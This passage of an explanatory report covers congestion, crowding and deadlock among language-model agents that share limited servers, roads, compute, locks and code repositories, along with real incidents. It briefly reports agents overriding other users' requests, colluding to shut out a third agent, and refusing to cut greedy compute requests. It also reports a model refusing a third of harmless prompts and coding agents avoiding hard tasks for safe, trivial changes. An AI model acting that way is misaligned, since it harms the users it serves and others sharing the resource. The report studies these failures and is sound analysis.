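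The average wait in this example is about three seconds. If the agents ignored the page and picked a server at random, each server would receive about 80 requests a second and, by the formula in the first section, the mean delay would be 50 milliseconds. An old report can therefore be much worse than none. Updating the page every second would cut the average wait caused by the switching to about 0.3 seconds. Ezaki and colleagues also note that acting on stale load information balances load poorly and causes oscillations.

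Each server in this example completes 100 requests a second whenever it has work, and together they finish everything the agents send. The whole loss comes from which agents choose which server and when, unlike at a narrow door, where pressure reduces the flow through the door itself. An operator would have to compare the busy server with the idle one to find the problem, because the busy server is working perfectly.

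Faster servers would help here, but in Braess's network the extra road caused the delay, and closing it or charging a toll to use it would bring journeys back towards 65 minutes. Poor choices can also waste capacity. If agents gave up after three seconds without cancelling their requests, about half of the servers' work would be useless, and retries would add to it.

### Whether learning removes the problem

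When people or programs face the same choice repeatedly, what they learn can cause these losses instead of preventing them. In Braess's network, each driver who discovers the shortcut shortens their own journey by taking it. Drivers keep switching until the journey takes 80 minutes, at which point no driver can save time by changing routes alone.

Learning does better in the El Farol problem, where it brings average attendance to the right level without central control, though attendance still swings around that average. Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent forecasting changed this, but he didn't test it. In the minority game, the same learning rule does better than coin flips when agents' strategies are varied, and much worse when many agents share strategies.

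Agents may also learn to aim for the wrong target. In the game that Mori and Johnson use, an agent scores a point for trying when there is room and for staying away when there is not. If seven agents share two places and all use the same probability of trying, the equilibrium is about 34%, but average demand matches capacity at 29%. If every agent learned perfectly, the service would be overloaded in 45% of rounds, compared with 32% if each agent tried at random 29% of the time.

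Experiments also give little evidence that learning solves the problem. Mori and Johnson cite tests in which human players kept oscillating and rarely reached equilibrium, and their own language-model agents had not settled close to the coin-flip baseline after up to 100 rounds. In Johnson's experiments with seven small language models, reinforcement learning (adjusting behaviour according to past rewards) increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents and reduced it when there was room for more. The coin-flipping agents in that comparison had an advantage because Johnson set their probability from the true capacity, which the learning agents were not given.

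The best case for learning is a theoretical result by Whitehead, which Mori and Johnson also cite. It predicts that reinforcement learning will eventually sort the El Farol players into some who always go to the bar and others who always stay home. That would end the swings in attendance, but the players who stay home would never benefit from the bar.

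## Experiments with language-model agents sharing limited capacity

Congestion theory predicts that agents that reason alike will crowd together even when each works for a different user. During 2026, several groups tested this by having language models play small games with too little capacity for all the agents. The agents usually make one choice per round, and no real service is involved, so the researchers know exactly how much work was possible and can measure how much the agents lost.

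### Two servers and a late status report

In the two-server simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, each of the 16 agents had four rounds to complete its job. In each round, it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. When a server received too many requests, it completed only those chosen by lottery, and the rejected agents could try again in the next round. Each agent's instructions were to finish its own job, and they included no goal for the group.

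In the simplest version, server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. In all 12 groups, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, agents that could see the previous round's request counts moved together from A to B and back, as the first section described, and the last two jobs finished in the fourth round. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner. The average wait per job fell from 1.25 rounds to 0.83. It would have been 0.5 if the agents had filled both servers from the start. Leaving the crowded server was a reasonable response to the counts, but it caused delays because the agents all did it at once.

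The main experiment added an outage in which server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered. The status report was two rounds old, so it listed A as unavailable until the deadline. Luna's groups missed 61% of deadlines under the basic instructions. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would then stay up, the groups missed only 7%. With a reminder of similar length that repeated the existing rules, they missed 52%.

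In this version, seeing the request counts could help agents meet deadlines. With one layout of the status report, groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they couldn't, because a single success at A appeared in the counts before the report showed it.

### Nine jobs and room for eight

Agents that know A is working still have to divide themselves between the servers. To study this step alone, Ezaki and colleagues had a program play the first three rounds, so every group reached the last round in the same position. Nine jobs remained, A could complete six and B two, and all nine agents received identical prompts. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

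min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

When all nine requests go to A, six jobs finish and B is idle. Sending seven to A and two to B completes eight, the maximum. Agents that can't communicate could each choose A independently with probability p. The expected number of completed jobs is then highest, at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. Even then, the group completes eight jobs only about 54% of the time, because too many or too few agents often pick A by chance.

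After seeing a record of one successful job at server A, four models (Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) crowded onto it and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. Sol and Opus crowded onto A even though they used a medium level of reasoning.

These agents weren't choosing well even for themselves. If the other eight all choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success at A but is certain to succeed at B. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained did not solve the problem. Sharing the record was still very useful to Sol, which completed only 2.1 jobs without it, but it hardly changed the totals for Luna and Haiku, because about half of their requests went to A even without the record.

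The cost of crowding onto A depends on how many jobs it can finish in time. With n jobs, capacities a and b, and h rounds left, the number of jobs lost when every agent always chooses A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

For the nine jobs, the formula gives a loss of 8 − 6 = 2. The loss falls to zero if only six jobs remain, or if the nine agents have two rounds instead of one. Haiku always chose A in these settings, and its losses matched the formula exactly. Luna also lost nothing in the two settings where the formula gives zero.

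### Why private numbers help some models

The most informative remedy was an unexplained random number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Out of eight possible jobs, the groups completed on average:

| Model | No number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
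| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The last two columns use the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both cases, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. The gain therefore came from making choices within a group less alike, as the variance formula in the previous section predicts. With a common number, every agent in 17 of Sol's 24 groups chose A, as before, while the other seven groups sent most of their requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

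Sol appears to have used the number as a threshold. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. A month earlier, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had found the same behavior in GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, 2026). In that study, four agents each decided whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third taking part. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that took part.

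Each agent's prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters of the kind software attaches to records. Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well when each agent had a different random identifier, with an average loss of 0.04 to 0.05, close to the 0.056 expected from independent random choices. When the whole group shared one identifier, every agent made the same choice in about nine groups in ten, and the average loss rose to about 0.2. The loss would have been 0.11 if no agent had ever taken part.

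Identifiers can fail even when they differ. One common type begins with its creation time, so identifiers made in the same millisecond share their leading digits. All of these identifiers fell in the lowest third, more than 90% of agents took part, and the loss reached 0.37 to 0.39. This failure differs from unanimity by chance because the average itself is wrong.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 answers from the three models tested, agents took part exactly when their number was below one third.

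In that task the agents knew the target share, but the agents choosing between servers had to work out what the number was for, and Haiku and Luna gained little or nothing from it. In another test, the researchers gave the agents an explicit rule: choose B if your number is below 0.22, otherwise choose A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs, rather than eight, because the count of low numbers varied from group to group. A weaker rule, which told only the agents with low numbers to choose B and let the rest choose freely, raised Haiku's total from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also moved to B. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An operator would therefore need to test even this simple remedy on each model.

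### A warning that keeps a road crowded

A warning about congestion can also push agents into it. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents chose each day between two identical roads. A road used by n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split takes 60 minutes and coin flips average 60.8. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and received one of four daily messages:

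| Message | Average journey (minutes) | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Swung between the roads, less strongly |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

The warning led agents to expect that the others would move to the emptier road, so they stayed where they were and that road remained almost empty. This lasted for all 100 rounds. With 47 agents on the busy road and 3 on the other, each agent on the busy road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching if no one else did. Unlike Braess's drivers, these agents made choices that were bad for themselves as well as for the group.

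Reasoning had mixed effects. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning switched on and 92 with it off. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents also became more likely to avoid the recommended road after the warning, but their journeys lengthened by only about three and five minutes, respectively. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

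Warning a minority of agents led to shorter average journeys than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents received a warning and the other 15 received travel times. It took 71 minutes when no agents were warned and 95 when all 20 were. Too many of the agents given travel times chose the emptier road and too few of the warned agents did, so mixing the two brought the group closer to an even split.

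Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Their journeys averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, as they would have if everyone had chosen at random. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, whereas nearly all the GPT agents avoided it. The comparison is imperfect because the people earned a bonus for short journeys and played at a different time from the agents.

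When people and warned agents shared the roads, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 71 minutes overall, but 80 for the agents and 44 for the people. If each agent had been driving for a user, those who delegated would have had the long trips, and the others would have had short ones because the agents avoided their road.

The way shared information is presented can matter as much as its content. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 agents on a simulated circle read where the others were, then chose whether to move forward, stay or move back. When each step was large, GPT-5.4 mini agents ended up together in all six runs if they read a short numerical summary and in none if they read a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5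 agents did the opposite. The agents had no goal and no scarce resource to share, so the experiment did not test congestion, but it suggests that changing the format of a status page might synchronise one company's agents while separating another's.

### Whether smarter agents overload more

Johnson found that learning increases overload when places are scarce and reduces it when they are plentiful. He claims that this pattern holds for more sophisticated populations in general, and that the effect reverses at about one place for every two agents. The ratio of places to agents is easy to calculate before deployment, so it would be a useful guide if the pattern held generally.

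Johnson's seven agents used six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one of them twice, and competed for between one and six places. Each model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate code then added up the probabilities that the model gave to numbers within capacity. Call this sum x, the forecast chance that there will be room. The agent tried for a place with probability

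px + (1 − p)(1 − x).

The agent's disposition p ranges from 1, where it acts on the forecast, to 0, where it does the opposite. The simplest population was the coin-flippers whose probability Johnson set from the true capacity. The other populations added different combinations of varied models, learning that adjusted p, and a tendency to form groups.

This design may explain much of the crossover. In the experiments with varied models and learning, the dispositions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If all the forecasts were equal, the agents would then try half the time on average, whatever the capacity. The binomial formula in the previous section gives the overload rates for seven independent agents that do this, and for seven that match their demand to capacity:

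| Places for seven agents | Overload when demand matches capacity on average | Overload when each agent tries half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four places, close to Johnson's crossover, although neither column requires a language model. With one place, Johnson's most elaborate population overloaded 92% of rounds, close to the 94% here. The match can't be exact because the real forecasts differed and the dispositions changed through learning. Even so, this is a poor test of intelligence because the coin-flippers have an advantage.

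The overload rate also does not measure unused places. Agents that try to use a six-place resource half the time rarely overload it, but on average they leave at least two places unused.

In this study, higher levels of "sophistication" added variety, learning or grouping, not reasoning ability, and the models were of similar size at every level. Johnson wrote the grouping mechanism as separate code and leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there were only six places but raised it by about 9 points when there were ten.

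Some agents won most rounds even though the resource was usually overloaded, because staying away from an overloaded resource also counted as a win. With only one place available, agents that tended to act on their forecasts won 84% of rounds, while 92% of rounds were overloaded. At least nine tenths of these wins must therefore have come from staying away, which would do little for a user who needed the place.

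Mori and Johnson come closer to testing capability, since they put large commercial models in the same kind of game. They ran 43 experiments with three or four agents, and each agent was given the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies exceeded it in 53.8%, and agents choosing by coin flip would exceed it in 31%.

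Coin flips are a hard standard to match because, as in the seven-agent game, the scoring rewards agents for trying more often. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that tries wins half the time, while one that stays away wins only an eighth of the time. When all four use the same probability, each tries in about 65% of rounds at equilibrium, and 57% of rounds are overloaded. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would at this equilibrium, and the larger ones did worse.

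The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the researchers added randomness, which Mori and Johnson say may confound the comparison between large and small models. With three large-model agents and one place, a cautious personality led to overload in 25% of rounds and an optimistic one in 89%. But the agents classed as conservative went an average of 73.5 rounds at a stretch without a place, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

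### A race for computing power

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a shared server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between two and eight units. If the requests added up to 20 or less, each agent received what it had asked for. If the total, S, was higher, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/S)².

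Under this rule, the server delivers 400/S units in total, so asking for more reduces what the group gets. If all five agents ask for four units, each receives four. If one then asks for eight, it receives 5.6 and the others 2.8. If they all ask for eight, each receives two. An agent that cares only about its own task should ask for eight, whatever the others do.

The researchers tried three prompts, which told agents to put their own task first, to put avoiding cuts first, or to pursue both without a stated priority. Losses were largest under the first prompt, but agents asked for too much under all three. Some agents refused to reduce their requests even though they received a report of the cuts after every round.

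The fall in useful throughput as agents ask for more is built into the experiment's rules, so the experiment is evidence about how agents respond to a bad incentive. It can't show whether real servers lose capacity in this way.

In another of their games, three agents queued for one graphics processor. Each needed ten hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. The first agent did this in four of six trials, but never for the second agent, which was already next in line. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to take all the cheap hours between them, leaving the second unable to finish its work. An $80 fee for the move made this outcome less common. This is a small example of crush-like harm, because cooperation between two agents shut out the third even though the processor never slowed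 down.

### Deadlock at a table of forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second one. Language models played the philosophers for up to 30 steps, all acting simultaneously without seeing one another's choices.

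GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that chose at random deadlocked in only 13%. With 20 to 30 games per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance. A higher deadlock rate didn't always mean fewer meals, since Grok's groups ate 0.44 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for random play.

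The researchers then varied the rules for Gemini, the model that did worst:

| Change to the game | Games with deadlock | Meals per step for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to think about what others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
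| A fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

The fixed rule was for even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. It added one paragraph to the prompt, while three rounds of messages required four to five times as many calls to the model. Thinking about the others helped here but made things worse on the two roads, so it does not always help agents that choose alike.

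Deadlocks were less common with ten philosophers, whereas in the earlier estimate deadlock becomes more likely as agents are added. That estimate assumed that any two agents could block each other. At this table, the main form of deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is harder to reach with ten. The larger table also has ten forks, so the number of forks per philosopher stays the same, and the result is only weak evidence about a growing population that shares a fixed resource.

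### The missing test of faster-is-slower

These experiments show that language-model agents can crowd onto one option, overload a small resource and deadlock. All the experiments used artificial games with at most 50 agents, and none isolated the faster-is-slower effect.

Most of the games make the effect impossible because agents cannot push harder. An agent choosing between servers can send only one request per round, and an agent in the El Farol games can make only one attempt per round. On the two roads, travel time depends on how many agents choose each road, and an agent cannot drive more aggressively. The race for computing power does let agents push harder, but the researchers set the penalty in advance.

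The closest result comes from the philosophers who were advised to wait at random. They grabbed forks less eagerly and ate nearly twice as many meals as Gemini's agents did under the ordinary instructions. However, the advice both slowed them down and made them act at different times, so patience may not explain the gain. The fixed rule for picking up forks required no waiting and produced far more meals, which suggests that the main problem was everyone doing the same thing at once.

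A direct test would need a server that spends some capacity on every request, including those it refuses, and agents that are free to retry or send several requests at once. Researchers could increase the urgency by shortening the agents' deadlines. If useful throughput then fell while the number of jobs and the server stayed the same, that would show the effect in agents. The test would also show whether agents send more requests when service gets worse, which these one-request games can hardly measure.

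## What happens when working agents share tools and services

Unlike the agents in most of those games, working agents can act as often as they like, and in many cases nobody knows the capacity until the agents reach it. The evidence is also rougher, because most of it comes from companies describing their own systems, and those companies rarely changed one thing at a time.

### Twenty agents and one locked file

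Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried to have many agents write one program together. In the first arrangement, which Cursor described in January 2026, the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor made each agent lock the file first. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin later gave the range as one to three in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

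These numbers fit saturation, which contention alone can explain. Under the scalability law, total output can't exceed two agents' work if an agent working alone would hold the lock for half its time, or three agents' work if it would hold the lock for a third. Updating a file takes far less time than that, but Lin reports that agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Evidence of throughput decline would be a smaller team that got more done, and Lin gives no figures for smaller teams. A few incidents were closer to deadlock. Some agents failed while holding the lock, and others tried to acquire a lock they already held, so they were in effect waiting for themselves.

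Cursor then let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Agents no longer had to wait for a lock, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. In the second account, Lin says the agents were avoiding contention and conflict. The hard parts of the program stayed undone, which a count of finished changes would not have shown.

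Locks sometimes work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Each task had its own lock file, so an agent that held a lock for too long blocked only that task.

This worked until the agents tried to compile Linux as one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so having 16 agents was no help. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of Linux in each test. The new compiler handled only a random selection of files, so any failure had to come from those files. Agents with different files found different bugs. The random selection spread the agents out, roughly as private random numbers did for some of the models choosing between two servers.

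### How Cursor got hundreds of agents to work together

Cursor solved this by separating planning from doing. In the final design, a planner splits the goal into tasks and can hand part of the goal to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code and reports back, without talking to other workers. Hundreds of workers ran this way for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of a web browser. At their peak they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

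To reach that rate, Cursor had to remove two of its quality controls. The first was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. It became an obvious bottleneck because there was only one for hundreds of workers.

The second was a rule that all code had to be correct before every commit. A single typing error could stop the whole team, as workers left their own tasks to fix it and many got in each other's way. This is the closest example of faster-is-slower in Cursor's account, because more agents working on a repair seem to have made it harder to finish. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests that an agent could clean up a separate copy before release. Lin gives no throughput figures from before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

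The agents also shared a machine. After Cursor limited their memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program at once. In a later run, the agents split the program into self-contained packages, spent far less time compiling and worked several times faster.

Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares the old system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual, with the same models and the same time limit. The difference was largest with the model Grok 4.5:

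| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 68,000 in about two hours | About one seventieth of that rate |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Result | Cursor paused the run before the two-hour mark | Passed 80% of the tests in four hours |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same piece of code and someone has to decide which version to keep. The old system had slightly more than one conflict per commit. If the new system kept up the same pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits and had at most about one conflict for every two commits, which is about half the old rate or less. Most of the drop in total conflicts came from the new system making far fewer commits.

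This is the clearest evidence here that working agents can waste capacity, since the busier team got less done. But it compares two ways of organising a team, not two team sizes, so it doesn't show that adding agents slowed the work. Conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor paused the old run, which would fit a self-sustaining overload. To confirm that, someone would have had to reduce the load and see whether the team recovered.

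Planners unaware of each other built the same thing twice, which was one cause of the waste. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the new system deals with this. Agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and workers flag files that have grown too large so that another agent can split them. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it handles only the conflicts, not all the work.

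### Proofs that a thousand agents can share

Even larger teams of agents have worked on mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

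The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues designed to remove a particular bottleneck (*Prove2Me*, 2026). In an ordinary Lean project, editing one file forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, even if the edit changes only a proof and not the statement it proves. Teams therefore merge their changes one at a time, and with many agents this queue limits the whole project.

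Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs and never changes the statement. An agent can use a statement in its own argument while another agent is still proving it. A new proof can't break other agents' work, because that work relies only on the statement. A shared map shows which unproved statements are ready to work on, so agents can spread out across them without negotiating.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then reproduced the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Earlier, when they ran about 100 agents on a single shared machine, memory, disk space or processing power ran out so often that they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. The agents' own demand caused this abrupt drop in throughput. The team then added capacity by giving each of the 1,000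 agents its own virtual machine.

One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks in a shared database. Cursor had used a locked file for this, and it worked badly. A database is built to handle many simultaneous writes, so the agents did not have to manage a lock.

The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in September. It had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, so the larger team doesn't account for all of the speedup. It used about two billion output tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes), a third as many as in September. That is roughly 70 million an hour, three times the September rate, from at least ten times as many agents, so the average agent wrote less than a third as much per hour. The agents may have been waiting for Lean to check their proofs or for the one lead to give them work, or they may have run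 out of useful things to do. The scalability law predicts this kind of loss for a team that is still short of its peak.

Other large projects also divided the work in advance. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents started from a blueprint, and the project had 100 milestones, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

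In all these successes, most agents could finish a piece of work without touching anyone else's, and the teams had a single owner who could stop a failing run and reorganise it. Proofs suit this division of work unusually well, because once the statements are fixed, a computer can check each piece separately. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) tested 180 configurations of agents on other kinds of work. Working together greatly improved results on tasks that agents could split up, but made them worse on tasks whose steps had to follow one another.

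### Agents that work for different people

No one divides the work among agents that have different owners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and result, but do worse as equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who shared things such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. Overriding requests is a small case of crush-like harm, since one user loses out to another user's agent. Both problems varied a lot between models and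 settings.

A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For food orders, it helped to block each agent from ordering until it had read its messages, which rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. The agents caused these failures, mostly by coordinating poorly. A simple shortage would also have affected the single agent, which had the same users to serve.

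Code repositories provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Programmers and agents usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which the repository's owners can accept or reject. *When Agents Collide* (2026) summarises a study of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. About 79% of them overlapped in time with another agent's request in the same repository. The article treats this as competition, although two requests can be open at once without touching the same code. Merge conflicts are a better measure, and a second study described in the article, of more than 142,000 agent pull requests, found them in 27.67%.

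That is a lot of potential rework, but it isn't clear how much of it came from conflicts between agents. The second study covered more than 59,000 repositories, which averaged only about 2.4 agent requests each, so many of the conflicting changes may have come from people. Neither figure shows whether throughput declined as agents were added.

Demand on code hosts is large. Amplifying estimates that Cursor's agents opened about 858,000 pull requests on public GitHub, the largest code host, in eight weeks from late August 2026, and that owners merged 72.7% of them. In a recent sample, users had opened only about three each, so limiting the heaviest users would have removed little of the load. The figures don't include GitHub's capacity, so they can't show whether the pull requests caused congestion.

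### Crawlers, robotaxis and human reviewers

Some automated programs put more load on a service than their share of visits suggests. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve.

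Bots use more resources per page view because they read everything, including obscure pages that only Wikimedia's central data centres hold. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Wikimedia's two percentages imply that a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. A limit on the number of requests would not account for this difference.

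Wikimedia also described a surge in December 2024, when former US president Jimmy Carter died and many people watched a long video of one of his debates. The traffic saturated some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. People triggered the surge, but crawlers were using capacity that would otherwise have absorbed it. These crawlers are much simpler than the agents discussed here, since they copy pages and make few decisions.

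In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. By Waymo's own account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the street for answers and added to the congestion.

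Because the cars all followed the same rule, the power cut led them to overload the confirmation service, much as identical agents overload a server by all choosing it. The waiting cars also took up road space, which delayed other drivers. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmation requests. Making the cars wait longer at junctions would have made the delays worse.

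Human attention can also be the bottleneck. Researchers use arXiv to share papers that journals have not yet reviewed, and volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear on the site. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again after the limit took effect, to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported.

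The rise is smaller than it looks, because October is a day longer than September. Submissions per day grew by only about 1%, well below the 3% a month needed to double in two years. The limit may have slowed growth, but one month is too little data to tell. It was unlikely to stop growth altogether, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to set the record. The danger here is that moderators become overloaded, and the submission figures don't show whether they checked fewer good papers as a result. AI added to the load mainly through people who used it to write papers, rather than through agents that submitted papers on their own.

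### Outages with no proven link to agents

Agents are not necessarily to blame when several services fail at once. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors began on 3 September 2026 at about 13:23 UTC at Anthropic (Claude), at 13:30 at xAI (Grok) and shortly before 15:00 at OpenAI (ChatGPT).

The companies have identified no common cause for these outages, and Anthropic described its own as an infrastructure issue. Concentration could explain their order, since users and agents that lost one service might have moved to the next and overloaded it. But none of the providers reported this, and the seven minutes between the first two outages is a short time for one to have caused the other this way. The case therefore can't count as evidence for any of the five failures, or that agents caused one.

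In November, failures at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to similar speculation. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and little sign that the failures were connected. Chase blamed a software bug, and United blamed a technology problem. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. This was an overload, but nobody has traced it to agents.

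Microsoft's failure more closely resembles a self-sustaining overload. A months-old bug coincided with more traffic and less server capacity. Demand overwhelmed the servers while they were recovering, as also happened at Amazon in October 2025. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that such cascading failures have been happening for decades and have nothing to do with AI-written code.

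AI may still have contributed indirectly. Experts told Walker that companies are rushing to update their software because AI models can find its weaknesses so quickly, and that faster coding has created bottlenecks in checking the new code. If they are right, human review is again the overloaded resource, and the harm appears later as faults in unrelated services. Nobody has shown that this caused the November failures.

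The number of complaints was also a poor guide to the number of failures. Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, received nearly six million reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it recorded only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five.

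## Markets with many automated traders

A market can run short of offers without anyone having to wait. Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose the book for one company's stock holds offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.90. An agent that has to sell 250 shares can do so at once, for an average of about $9.98. A second agent with 250 shares to sell then finds offers for only 50, at $9.90. The shortage shows up first as a lower price, even though the exchange's computers may be working perfectly.

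The shared resource that runs out in a market is liquidity, other people's willingness to take the other side of a trade. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They can cancel their offers in a fraction of a second, so liquidity can disappear just when sellers need it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

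On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, the US market regulators, reconstructed the event in a joint report. MarketWatch published an edited version as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

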